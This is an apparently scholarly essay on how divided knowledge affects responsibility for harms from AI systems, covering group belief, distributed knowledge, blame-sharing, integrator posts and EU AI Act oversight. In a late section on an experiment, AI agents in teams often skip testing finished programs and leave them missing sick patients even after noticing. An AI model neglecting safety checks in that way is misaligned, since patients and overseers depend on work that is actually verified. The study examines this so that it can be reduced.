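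The tobacco case is less of a problem for Bird, because a company that selects evidence to suit its profits has no mechanism for making its statements more likely to be true. Lackey therefore raises a different case against his account, in which everyone has forgotten Dr. N.'s result and scientists come to believe the opposite, teach it and approve drugs that depend on it. Bird would apparently have to say that the scientific community still knows the result even though all its members deny it, unless their belief cancels the knowledge.

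Povich replies that the forgotten paper may instead undermine the new belief, because the community failed to use a reliable method, searching its own literature. This is a reasonable criticism of the scientists, but it better supports the claim that they should have known the result than the claim that the community knew it. The difference is often small for responsibility, since the knowledge condition covers what people could and should have known.

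Lackey doesn't return to the simple summative account, because adding up members' beliefs can produce contradictions. She imagines 99 prison guards in three groups of 33. Each group has good reason to believe that a different inmate, and only that one, is planning an escape. All 99 guards believe that someone is planning an escape, but for each of the three suspects, 66 guards believe that he is not. If a group believes whatever most of its members believe, the guards collectively believe both that someone is planning an escape and that nobody is.

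Lackey's own view lies between the two camps. As Brown, in *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence*, summarizes it, a group's belief is justified only if:

- a significant proportion of the members who are responsible for the group's beliefs on the matter justifiably hold the belief themselves, for reasons that are consistent when combined;
- the total evidence that members have, and should have had, supports it well enough.

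On this view, the company with three reviewers isn't justified in believing that its model is safe, because no reviewer believes it. The company also isn't clearly justified in believing that the model is unsafe. All three reviewers believe that, but their reasons conflict, because each accepts the premises that the other two reject. This result is uncomfortable because everyone whose job is to judge the model's safety would vote against releasing it. The company can still avoid releasing the model if it releases only models that it is justified in believing safe.

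### From knowledge to understanding

Even if organizations can know things, they may not be able to understand them. The release software stops a version that fails its tests, but it can't work out what would happen if a hospital changed its routines. In *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, Khalifa and Goldberg think that people who say a scientific community understands something are speaking loosely, and are really describing how the community helps individual scientists understand. Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, likewise describes ways collaborators can aid or extend an individual's thinking without making the group itself a knower.

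A defender of the organizational view could reply that a company understands its system when it can reliably answer questions about what would happen if something changed. It might do this by sending each question to the right specialist and combining the answers. But questions like the one about crowded nights depend on facts held by different specialists, and no specialist will receive such a question unless somebody notices which facts belong together.

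### When a group can be held responsible

A group needs more than knowledge to be responsible. List and Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency* gives three conditions for responsibility: the group faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options, and controls which one it takes. List later restated these conditions as moral agency, access to the relevant information, and free choice, and he considers a group responsible if it meets all three. An AI developer could meet them.

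- **A morally significant choice.** Releasing a triage model can save or cost lives. A developer can judge such a choice morally if it has procedures for asking whether a release would be wrong and for acting on the answer. A safety policy that nobody consults would not be enough.
- **The ability to judge.** List thinks a corporation is at least as well placed as an individual to learn what its actions are likely to cause, and "reasonable access" to information is sufficient. The triage model's manufacturer employed both the designer and the tester, and it could have asked nurses how often readings go missing. It would have a better excuse if no available test could have revealed the problem.
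- **Control.** The developer must have had a real alternative, and its own decision must have made the difference. It usually controls whether and when to release a model, but has less control over what hospitals then do with it. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, it can no longer recall the model.

List's main example of the need for group responsibility is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found extremely poor safety standards throughout the operating company, yet nobody was found legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Holding the company responsible would fill this gap. But List warns that an undesirable gap doesn't by itself show that a group is responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when an unforeseeable crowd causes a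 stampede.

Under these conditions, a company too badly organized to judge its own choices would, awkwardly, be less responsible than a careful competitor. List therefore suggests that the law should let powerful organizations operate in high-stakes settings only if they can show that they are fit to be held responsible. Under that proposal, an AI developer without a working way to judge its releases should not release high-risk systems. Courts can also add up what different employees knew and attribute the total to the company.

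Blaming a company also may not achieve everything people want from blame. List thinks companies almost certainly have no conscious experiences, so they can't feel guilt or shame. But a company can lose money or permission to operate, and it can change its procedures. People who think blame exists to prevent harm may find this sufficient, but a family that wants someone to feel remorse will still look for a person to blame.

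### What individuals still answer for

Holding a company responsible need not excuse its staff. List names three kinds of role for which individuals may answer, as far as they played them knowingly and voluntarily:

- carrying out the group's decisions, as managers and officials do;
- authorizing them, as directors, owners and sometimes regulators do;
- designing the organization, as its founders and policymakers do.

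These individual shares may add up to less than the company's responsibility. In the three-reviewer case, nobody voted for the conclusion that the model was safe, so a rule that blamed only those who supported the release would blame no reviewer. If a committee voted nine to nothing for a dangerous release, a rule that blamed only people whose vote decided the outcome would also blame nobody, because no single member could have changed the result. To avoid this problem, List suggests counting someone as a contributor if their act was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. Each of the nine votes meets this test because it belongs to a group of five that would have been just enough to pass the release.

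Some individuals in the three-reviewer case may also be at fault for things other than their votes. Whoever chose a procedure that ignores split votes could have seen that it might approve a model that every reviewer thought unsafe. If the reviewers saw the final result and kept quiet, each knew that the company was about to do something they believed was dangerous. The gap that List describes is therefore largest when nobody sees the combined result, and much smaller when the company has to show it to the reviewers.

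Porter and colleagues think that a company's responsibility ultimately reduces to its members' agency. List replies that employees make a company's actions possible without being the agent that performs them, just as a person's brain and muscles do for that person's actions. The comparison is weaker than it looks because employees, unlike muscles, can object to what the company is doing.

### Whether a supply chain is a group agent

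The argument so far concerns single organizations, but understanding of an AI system is often divided among several. The designer and tester of the triage model work for the manufacturer, the nurse works for the hospital, and the official works for the regulator. Even if each organization can know things that none of its members knows, the three together may not form anything that could know about the crowded nights.

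Bird, in *When is There a Group that Knows?*, treats when a collection of people becomes more than the sum of its members as a separate question. In LSE's *Who Knows?*, Kallestrup lists three features of such a group: an organizational structure, common goals with an agreed way of pursuing them, and joint intentions. The supply chain mostly lacks all three. It has contracts and reporting duties but no shared management. The manufacturer wants to sell the model, and the hospital wants to treat patients. The regulator may have to act against either of them, and would do its job less well if it shared the manufacturer's goals and intentions.

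Whether separate organizations can together know something that none of them knows alone depends partly on the account of groups. Gilbert thinks that two people playing a casual game of catch can form a group, so a manufacturer and a hospital that agreed on how to use a model safely might count as one. That would give them obligations to each other, but it wouldn't combine what they know. List distinguishes a group agent from people who merely act together, such as two people carrying a sofa downstairs, whose actions can be explained without a third agent. Bird allows the loosely organized scientific community to be a knower, but he still requires its parts to work together closely enough. Pharr (2025), in *Are Philosophers Functionally Integrated Enough to Socially Know?*, asks whether academic philosophers meet that standard. A supply chain might come closer if its members ran a shared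 system that collected incident reports, matched them with the model's known weaknesses and triggered a warning or a recall.

Most chains that only exchange contracts and test reports are probably not group agents. The manufacturer, the hospital and the regulator can then each be responsible for what it knew and what it failed to ask, but no single organization knew about the crowded nights. If anyone is responsible for the whole failure, it must be the people and organizations in the chain, individually or together.

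## The view that people who each know a part are responsible together

People can be responsible together for something without forming an organization. Suppose two hikers who have never met see a man trapped under a log that takes two people to lift, and both walk on. Each has done something wrong. Some logicians and philosophers treat divided knowledge similarly. On their view, people who each know part of the truth about an AI system can share responsibility for the harm it does if their combined knowledge would have been enough to prevent it.

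### What people know between them

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, distinguished several ways in which a group can know a fact. They were writing about networks of computers, but three of their definitions are useful for people too:

- Everyone knows the fact if each member knows it.
- Someone knows the fact if at least one member knows it.
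- The group has distributed knowledge of the fact if a person who knew everything that each member knows would know it.

If everyone in a group knows something, then someone does, and if someone does, the group has distributed knowledge of it. The reverse doesn't hold. The three Chicago police officers had distributed knowledge of where the missing boy probably was, but none of them knew it.

Logicians usually say that a person knows a fact if it holds in every situation that the person can't rule out. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if it holds in every situation that no member can rule out.

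A simpler version of the invented hospital has only two people. A tester knows that the triage model misreads scanned records, but not which kind of records this hospital uses. The manager knows that the hospital uses scanned records, but not that the model misreads them. There are four possible situations, because the model may or may not misread scans and the hospital may use scanned or typed records. The tester can rule out the two in which the model reads scans well, and the manager can rule out the two in which the hospital uses typed records. The model will fail in the one remaining situation, so the pair has distributed knowledge that it will fail, although neither person knows this.

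Halpern and Moses use the term "fact discovery" for turning distributed knowledge into knowledge that some member has. Their example is deadlock in a network, where computers are stuck waiting for each other. The deadlock is distributed knowledge from the start, but a detection program has to find it.

### Knowing how to prevent the harm

Under a common principle, people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, argue that they must also have known how to do otherwise. In their example, a truck with failed brakes is approaching an intersection. The driver of a car could avoid a collision by either speeding up or slowing down, but only one will work, and she can't tell which because she doesn't know the truck's speed. If she chooses wrongly, she isn't to blame, but a self-driving car that had received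 the truck's exact speed by radio would be. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) makes the same point about a man who draws the wrong straw.

Naumov and Tao extend this idea to groups. On their definition, a group is blameworthy for an outcome if:

- the outcome occurred;
- the members had a plan, with one action for each of them, that would have prevented the outcome in every situation that no member could rule out, whatever people outside the group did.

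Suppose that only the manager decides whether the hospital uses the triage model, and decides to use it. The result counts as harm if more patients suffer than would have suffered without the model. The model misreads the hospital's scans, which causes harm. Who is to blame depends on what would have happened if the manager had withheld the model.

In the first case, withholding the model never does harm, because nurses working alone do as well as nurses with a sound model, which only saves them time. The manager can't tell whether the model is sound, but withholding it would have kept patients safe either way. The manager is therefore individually blameworthy, despite not knowing about the fault. The tester is not, because the tester could not have guaranteed the patients' safety.

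In the second case, withholding a sound model also harms patients, because nurses working alone miss some patients whom it would catch. A faulty model misses even more than they do, so the manager risks harming patients by either using the model or withholding it. Neither the manager nor the tester is blameworthy alone. But the pair is blameworthy, because together they can rule out every situation except the real one, in which withholding the model prevents the harm.

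| Situation | Who can rule it out | If the manager uses the model | If the manager withholds it, case one | If the manager withholds it, case two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model misreads scans, hospital uses scans (the real situation) | Nobody | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Model misreads scans, hospital uses typed records | The manager | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| Model reads scans well, hospital uses scans | The tester | No harm | No harm | Harm |
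| Model reads scans well, hospital uses typed records | Both | No harm | No harm | Harm |

In case two the tester contributes only information, but sometimes both people also have to act. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Distributed Knowing How*, describe two doctors whose patient has two illnesses. Each doctor is sure about one illness but unsure about the other, and the right treatment for each depends on whether the patient has both. Neither doctor knows which treatment to give, but together they know how to cure the patient.

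### Where the definition and moral blame part

The verdict in case one is hard to accept as a moral judgement. Naumov and Tao don't require the blameworthy person to know that the outcome will happen, because a murderer is to blame even without learning that the victim died. But the murderer meant to kill, whereas the manager knew of a safe option and may have had no reason to suspect any danger. By the same definition, a careful driver who hits a cyclist is blameworthy, because staying at home would certainly have prevented the collision.

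The definition also implies that a blameworthy group stays blameworthy when anyone is added to it. If the tester and the manager are to blame, so are the tester, the manager and a hospital porter who has never heard of the model. Naumov and Tao accept this, and point out that people blame millennials for the decline of American cheese without implying that no millennial likes it. One can get a more exact answer by looking for the smallest group that meets the definition, which in case two is the tester and the manager.

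Naumov and Tao show that a blameworthy group always knows, again in the distributed sense, that it will be blameworthy if the outcome occurs. In case two, neither the tester nor the manager knows that they will share the blame, so neither meets clause (b) of the tracing condition, at least if that clause requires actual awareness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could therefore agree that the pair is blameworthy and still deny that anyone was properly in control.

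### Whether they could have talked

The most serious objection to the definition is that it gives the same result whether or not the tester and the manager could have talked. They might share an office, or work on different continents under contracts that forbid them to discuss the model. Naumov and Tao describe a game in which everyone acts once, with no earlier step for exchanging information.

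The first problem with this view is the concept of distributed knowledge itself, which Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, call a kind of hypothetical knowledge. They compare 12 definitions, which differ in how much a group's members can share, in what form and order they can share it, and in whether all of them or only one must end up knowing the fact. On the most common definition, it doesn't matter how members would share what they know, or whether they could put it into words. A tester who has a reliable feel for when the model goes wrong but can't describe it might count as contributing to the group's knowledge on that definition but not on a stricter one.

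Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, go further and call it a misconception that distributed knowledge is what members could learn by talking. Two people can have distributed knowledge that "the model is faulty and the manager doesn't know it", but the manager can never know this, because learning of the fault makes the second half false. They suggest thinking of distributed knowledge as what an outsider with access to everyone's information would know.

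This example depends on a statement about somebody's ignorance. For facts that aren't about what anyone knows, such as whether the model will fail, *Learning What Others Know* (2021) shows that a group can make a fact common knowledge by sharing everything if and only if it already has distributed knowledge of that fact. So the tester and the manager could in principle have learned the truth by sharing what they knew, though they may not have had the means or a reason to talk.

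We can add a step to the game that lets the two people talk, but in case two this doesn't make either of them blameworthy alone for not talking. Neither has a plan that is certain to work, because the manager might ignore the tester's warning and the tester might not answer the manager's question. So only the pair is blameworthy, though now for something the two of them could really have done. If the tester sends the warning and the manager ignores it, the manager alone is blameworthy.

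Giving more people the power to stop the system wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) look for arrangements in which at least a chosen number of agents are responsible for every harm. In one example, two AI agents each decide where three factories will dump their waste. The fish in a lake die only if too many factories dump into it. Each agent can save all the fish by spreading its waste evenly over three lakes, whatever the other does, so both are responsible if any fish die. But their model doesn't cover agents who lack knowledge. A tester who could veto the triage model still wouldn't know whether to veto it at this hospital.

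### The cost of coordinating

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) make group blame depend on how hard it would have been for the group to coordinate. They begin with 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each can say that his own choice made almost no difference. The group still seems clearly to blame, unless the fishermen had no way of coordinating, for example because they spoke different languages.

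For each way the group could have coordinated, they take the amount by which it would have made the harm less likely and multiply it by (*N* − extra cost) / *N*. *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost excuses the group. The group's degree of blame is the highest result. If a phone call between the tester and the manager would certainly have prevented a harm that was otherwise certain, and the call cost 5 when *N* is 100, their degree of blame is 0.95. If strict confidentiality rules raised the cost to 90, it is 0.10.

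These figures depend on an estimate of how likely the harm was, but Friedenberg and Halpern write that it is "certainly not clear" what a group's epistemic state, meaning its beliefs and its confidence in them, should be. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 2% chance that the model misreads scans, and the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that this hospital uses them. Ignoring costs, the pair's degree of blame is 0.02 by the manager's beliefs and 0.5 by the tester's. It is 1 if we combine what they know, but neither of them holds that combined belief.

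Friedenberg and Halpern allow blame to be judged using either one member's beliefs or the beliefs that society thinks a reasonable person should have had. The second option is better, because a manager shouldn't be blamed less for never having wondered about the model's limits. Blame then depends on what each person ought to have found out.

They divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing benefits or costs. Each member's share is the blame they add when they join the group, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. If we apply this to Naumov and Tao's verdicts, the manager gets all the blame in case one. In case two, whichever of the tester and the manager joins later completes the knowledge, so they get half each. The porter adds nothing in any order and gets nothing.

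This neatly solves the problem of larger groups, but blame may not always divide so cleanly. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from how its ingredients combine. The equal split in case two also doesn't depend on who could more easily have spoken up. Friedenberg and Halpern's measure can account for this because it includes each person's costs.

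### Duties to ask, warn and share

A moral version of the view starts from what each person should do about other people's ignorance. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) formalizes one such duty using the 1969 murder of Tatiana Tarasoff. Her killer, Prosenjit Poddar, had told a psychiatrist at the University of California that he meant to buy a gun and murder her. In the paper's simplified version, her parents could have saved her by taking her away in the right month, but only the university knew which month. The parents are therefore not to blame, but the university is, because it knew how they could have prevented her death. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists who determine that a patient is dangerous, or should do so by the standards of their profession, must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may require a warning.

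The formal duty gives odd results for the tester. In case one, the tester knew how the manager could have prevented the harm, since withholding the model was always safe. But the porter knew that too, so the porter is equally to blame for not speaking. In case two, the tester is not to blame, because they couldn't say whether this hospital should use the model. Yet the tester could have written "Do not use with scanned records", and the manager would have known what to do. Naumov and Tao require the warning party to know one fixed action that will work. This excludes conditional advice, which most product warnings contain and which a moral duty to warn should cover.

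The manager also has duties. Before he helped formulate the tracing condition, Jeroen van den Hoven argued that people who work with expert computer systems often depend on information they cannot check, and so aren't morally responsible for the accidents it leads them to cause. He called this dependence "epistemic enslavement". *How to be a responsible slave* (2009) objects that it is very common and doesn't automatically destroy a person's autonomy.

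Van den Hoven's remedy was what *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development* calls "meta-task responsibility", an earlier duty to make sure that one can carry out one's other responsibilities properly. A pilot fulfills such a duty by checking the aircraft before flying. The manager may be unable to judge each of the model's scores, but can ask beforehand whether anyone has tested the model on scanned records.

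Schwenkenbecher (2022), in *How We Fail to Know*, applies this kind of thinking to groups. She argues that people have duties about what others know and believe as well as what they themselves know, and that they can hold such a duty collectively when none of them could do the necessary work alone. The tester and the manager could hold a joint duty to find out whether the model suits the hospital, because each has only half of the answer. She also separates first-order from higher-order ignorance. Not knowing that the model will fail would be first-order, and not knowing that somebody else has the missing half would be higher-order. Higher-order ignorance is often the greater obstacle, because people don't ask for an answer they don't know exists.

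These duties need limits. An abstract for a talk at the University of Oxford defines "collective inaction" as an unintended failure to do something together that was feasible and that each person had reason to do as part of the group. By this definition, the tester and the manager did not fail if they had no way of finding each other. It is also impractical for everyone to share everything they know with everyone else. A system might have 200 people working on it, which would mean 19,900 pairs of people, and a manager who receives every test result will probably overlook the important one.

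People may also have good reasons for not asking. *Socializing Responsibility* (2018) argues that people can form beliefs responsibly and still be wrong, because they rely on society for signs of who is trustworthy. A manager who sees an official approval mark may reasonably assume that somebody has tested the model on common types of record. The chapter suggests that institutions may then be responsible for the individual's ignorance. That would support the manager's excuse, but also move responsibility from individuals back to organizations.

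### Blame for silence and blame for the harm

Suppose the tester should have warned hospitals and the manager should have asked about scans, but both failed to do so through carelessness. They may be to blame only for their silence, and not for the harm to patients.

One reason for separating the two is luck. A second tester might be equally careless about an identical model but have customers who all use typed records, so that no patient is harmed. If the two testers made the same mistake with the same information, it seems unfair to blame one more than the other. On this view, both are to blame only for keeping quiet.

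But people ordinarily hold others responsible for harm that results from an earlier failure, as with the drunk driver who can no longer control the car. The duty to warn about scanned records exists to prevent this harm. If a warning from the tester or a question from the manager would each have been enough, then either could have prevented the harm alone, unlike a member of a committee that voted nine to nothing, who could not have changed the result alone. Each may then be fully responsible for the harm, instead of taking half the blame as the Shapley value suggests.

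A person who stayed silent should be blamed for the resulting harm only if they could have foreseen harm of that kind. The tester could have foreseen it without knowing about this hospital, since any tester can guess that some hospitals use scanned records. The manager could have known that a tool may work badly on records its makers never tried, even without suspecting this particular fault. Both probably share responsibility for the patients' injuries as well as for their own silence.

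In the original case of the crowded nights, the designer and the nurse together know enough to distrust the model's scores on those nights. If ignoring the scores would have kept patients safe, they could be the smallest blameworthy group under Naumov and Tao's definition. But the nurse had no reason to think that anyone at the manufacturer needed to hear about late blood pressure readings. The nurse is therefore hardly to blame for the harm, despite having half the knowledge needed to prevent it.

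## The view that knowledge may be divided if someone is appointed to join it

The nurse had no reason to contact the manufacturer, and the designer had no reason to visit a crowded ward. Perhaps somebody should have had the job of putting their facts together. On this view, experts may each know only part of an AI system as long as an integrator, who may be a person or an office, is appointed to combine what they know into one judgement about it.

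Appointing an integrator changes who is to blame for not knowing. Negligent ignorance doesn't excuse people, but it is hard to call someone negligent for not finding out something when that was never their job. It is the integrator's job, so an integrator who never asks how often blood pressure readings go missing should have known about the crowded nights, and therefore meets the knowledge condition. The designer, the tester and the nurse still answer for their own parts.

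An integrator also makes sharing more practical. If 200 people work on a system, each can report to one integrator instead of to all the others. But the integrator then has to make sense of 200 reports.

### Three kinds of integrator

Integrators differ in how much they need to understand:

- An expert understands the whole system well enough to predict how it will behave when something changes.
- A coordinator knows who knows what, and brings the right people's knowledge together.
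- A signatory confirms that everyone else has finished their part, and signs.

In the invented hospital, an expert who knew both what the software does with a missing reading and how a busy ward works would see the danger directly. This person would satisfy the moderate version of the requirement that one person understand the system, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could welcome the appointment.

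A coordinator might find the same danger without understanding it in advance. Suppose the coordinator asks all the specialists to list what they assume about other people's work, then sends each list to everyone else. The designer writes that readings are rarely missing, and the nurse replies that on crowded nights they usually are. The coordinator only has to notice that one specialist has contradicted another. This works less well for an assumption that nobody thinks to write down, or for a danger that appears only when someone compares three or four lists that don't contradict each other.

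A signatory would check whether the designer's, tester's and official's paperwork was complete. It was, so the signatory would approve the model. The family of an injured patient would then know who had approved it, but nobody would know any more about the model itself.

An organization could describe all three as "the person responsible for the safety of the system", so it helps to look at how institutions that rely on integrators define the post.

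### How three institutions define the post

Nuclear power, medicine manufacturing and British finance all use integrators of some kind.

| Post | What the holder must know | What the holder may take on trust | What the holder answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design authority of a nuclear plant | Why the design is as it is, what it assumes, and how changing one part affects the others | Detailed knowledge of particular systems, which outside designers keep under contract | The integrity of the whole design |
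| Qualified Person for medicines in the EU | The manufacturing steps they take responsibility for, in detail | Colleagues' checks, audits, and confirmations from other Qualified Persons | Whether each batch complies with the law, its authorization and good manufacturing practice |
| Senior manager in a UK financial firm | The risks in their own area and how the firm controls them | Work they delegate to suitable people and oversee | Failing to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area |

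Many companies design a nuclear plant together, and the plant may outlast some of them. In *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (INSAG-19, 2003), an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency therefore proposed that every operator have a design authority that formally approves all changes to the plant. The authority may assign parts of the work to "responsible designers", such as the firm that supplied the steam generators, but it can't delegate its overall responsibility. It must know enough about every part to understand the designers' results and what they imply for the rest of the plant.

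Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors a more detailed version in *Design Authority Capability* (2025). ONR expects the authority to be able to understand "the totality of the design" and the safety case, the written argument that the plant is safe. The authority should even be able to reproduce the design calculations, though ONR accepts that this will normally depend on a close relationship with a responsible designer.

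The design authority is usually an office rather than a single expert. ONR describes it as the combined capabilities of individual post holders, and an operator may spread it over several departments under one head. The knowledge can then be divided again inside the office that is supposed to join it, and the head may be closer to a coordinator than an expert.

Appointing an integrator also doesn't guarantee that the knowledge will survive. According to the IAEA's *Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), operators have found since the 1980s that they had lost information about why their plants were designed as they were. They often noticed only when they planned a major change. The IAEA warns that any attempt to reconstruct all of this information will probably fail.

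It isn't obvious who should hold such a post for an AI system. INSAG-19 contrasts nuclear power with aviation, where a manufacturer gets a certificate for a whole type of aircraft. Each nuclear plant tends to be a unique combination of equipment and site, so the IAEA gives the role to the operator, often the only organization with a view of the whole plant. A triage model is like an aircraft in that many hospitals use the same product. But the crowded-night failure comes from combining the model with a ward's routines, which suggests that each hospital also needs an integrator with access to the manufacturer's knowledge.

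A **Qualified Person** must certify each batch of medicine before anyone may sell it in the EU. Every company with a manufacturing authorization must name at least one, and EU law sets the education and experience that person needs, as *Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?* explains.

The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) gives the rules for certification. The Qualified Person must personally ensure only three things:

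- the company's authorization permits the certification;
- the company has met any additional national requirements;
- the certification is on record.

The Qualified Person is also responsible for 21 points, such as whether the tests met the specification and whether staff have finished investigating any problems. They may delegate these checks, and several Qualified Persons may share responsibility for different steps if they agree on the division in writing. The European Commission accepts that a Qualified Person has to rely on the company's quality system, but asks for continuing assurance that "this reliance is well founded".

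The tasks a Qualified Person must do personally are thus ones a signatory could do, but a Qualified Person must also know the steps in detail and take account of any deviation that might affect compliance. A Qualified Person for AI might check that every new version of the triage model had passed its required tests. But they would be certifying that the model matched its specification, and the model that fails on crowded nights does match it. For a medicine, the company that holds the marketing authorization is responsible for safety and effectiveness over the product's lifetime.

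Under the UK's Senior Managers regime, each senior manager at a financial firm has a written statement of their responsibilities. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area of responsibility. Managers may delegate, but they must choose suitable people and oversee them.

The Bank of England's model risk rules for banks, SS1/23, require a more specific post. A bank that uses its own models to calculate how much capital it needs must make a senior manager responsible for its whole system for managing model risk. The manager must ensure that people independent of the developers check the models, but doesn't have to check them personally. The developers, owners and users of each model remain responsible for it. If the bank buys a model, it should also verify the vendor's assumptions and test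 its own use of the model. A hospital that checked a purchased model this way might well discover how it handles missing readings.

UK regulators don't plan separate rules for AI because they think the Senior Managers regime and SS1/23 already cover it. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports complaints that it is too burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they don't fully understand. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) replied that it is reasonable to expect managers to have some understanding of these systems.

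The FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI in October 2026. The lawyer David Rundle complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they did little to clarify what the regulator expects. In November the FCA published its expectations for AI agents and reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. That establishes who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, but a manager still needs to know how much to find out before allowing the firm to use one.

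### Human overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides the making of a competent overseer between two companies. Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, which develops a high-risk system or has it developed. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much;
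- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or override that output, or stop the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them.

Article 14 therefore concerns what the system enables overseers to understand, and Article 26 concerns whether they can use that opportunity. Neither requires anyone to show that a particular overseer understands the system. The tracing condition's phrase "in the position to understand" is similar, and it raises the same question of how close to understanding a person must be. The required understanding is also limited to what is relevant and proportionate, so it is closer to the moderate version of the single-understander requirement than to the strong one.

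The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule guards against one person's mistake, but both people check the same match, so it doesn't join different kinds of knowledge.

The two articles could work well in the invented hospital. If the manufacturer's instructions said that the model treats a missing blood pressure reading as normal, a trained nurse would probably realize what this means for crowded nights, and would then be the integrator. But this depends on the manufacturer recognizing the rule as a limitation worth mentioning, and on the nurse having time to think about it.

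Neither duty applies yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed both from August 2026 to December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including emergency triage, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### An experiment with teams of AI agents

The best recent evidence on whether it helps to appoint someone to join divided knowledge comes from AI agents, not people. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. They tested five of Anthropic's models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

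In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

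The ordinary team had a project manager and eight coders, each of whom wrote one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

The researchers then tried changing the team. In one version, the manager appointed a coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change anyone's code. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out what the program had to do to be safe. The researchers tested the same changes on a second task, building a program that recommends news articles. Its safety score was based on how few of the recommended articles were misinformation.

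| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team, sepsis task (percentage points) | Gain over the ordinary team, news task (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

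These are estimates across all five models. On the sepsis task, a safety lead alone closed the average gap, although it did not help the oldest model. On the news task it barely helped, and the lead and document together were the most reliable. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help on either task, even with instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole program was also not enough, nor was telling them to take concerns to the manager.

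Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed that it was missing sick patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. On the sepsis task, these differences accounted statistically for 84% of the single agent's advantage and 76% of the safety lead's. They explained much less on the news task. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so the percentages don't prove what caused the gains.

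"Safer" has a narrow meaning here, since a program that treated every patient would catch all the sepsis cases and get a perfect safety score. A lead whose job was to reach the safety goal would push the team towards spending more, which may or may not be right for a hospital.

The experiment supports giving somebody the explicit job of looking at the whole. It is weaker evidence about joining knowledge that only specialists have, because the agents all ran on the same model, every coder could read the others' work, and they all knew both goals. Any of them could have tested the whole program. The designer of the triage model, by contrast, can't learn what happens on a ward by reading a colleague's code.

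There are other reasons to be cautious about applying this result to human teams. An AI agent that sticks to its assigned task may be following instructions closely, as its training encourages. People may stay silent because they fear a manager or don't want to embarrass a friend, and making a colleague the safety lead wouldn't remove those motives. Still, Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffused responsibility from research on people, including a classic 1968 study of bystanders in emergencies. It would be surprising if clear assignments made no difference to people, but this study didn't test any human teams.

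### Whether the post only absorbs blame

The most serious objection to appointing integrators is that they may become what Elish calls moral crumple zones, people who take the blame for a wider failure. They protect the reputation of the technology and the organization behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only the signal sent to the valve. The operators still took much of the blame.

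Elish was writing about operators, but the objection applies to integrators too. A company that wants to avoid blame has a reason to appoint a signatory, since doing so is easy and gives the public someone to accuse. The appointment may make the system less safe if the other specialists stop worrying about problems that now seem to be the integrator's job.

Defenders of integrators reply that integrators must be given authority and information. INSAG-19 treats the power to reject changes as especially important to the design authority's role. ONR also wants the design authority to be independent of the people who run the plant, to report to the board, and to have immediate access to relevant information. The safety lead in the AI experiment was allowed to change any part of the program.

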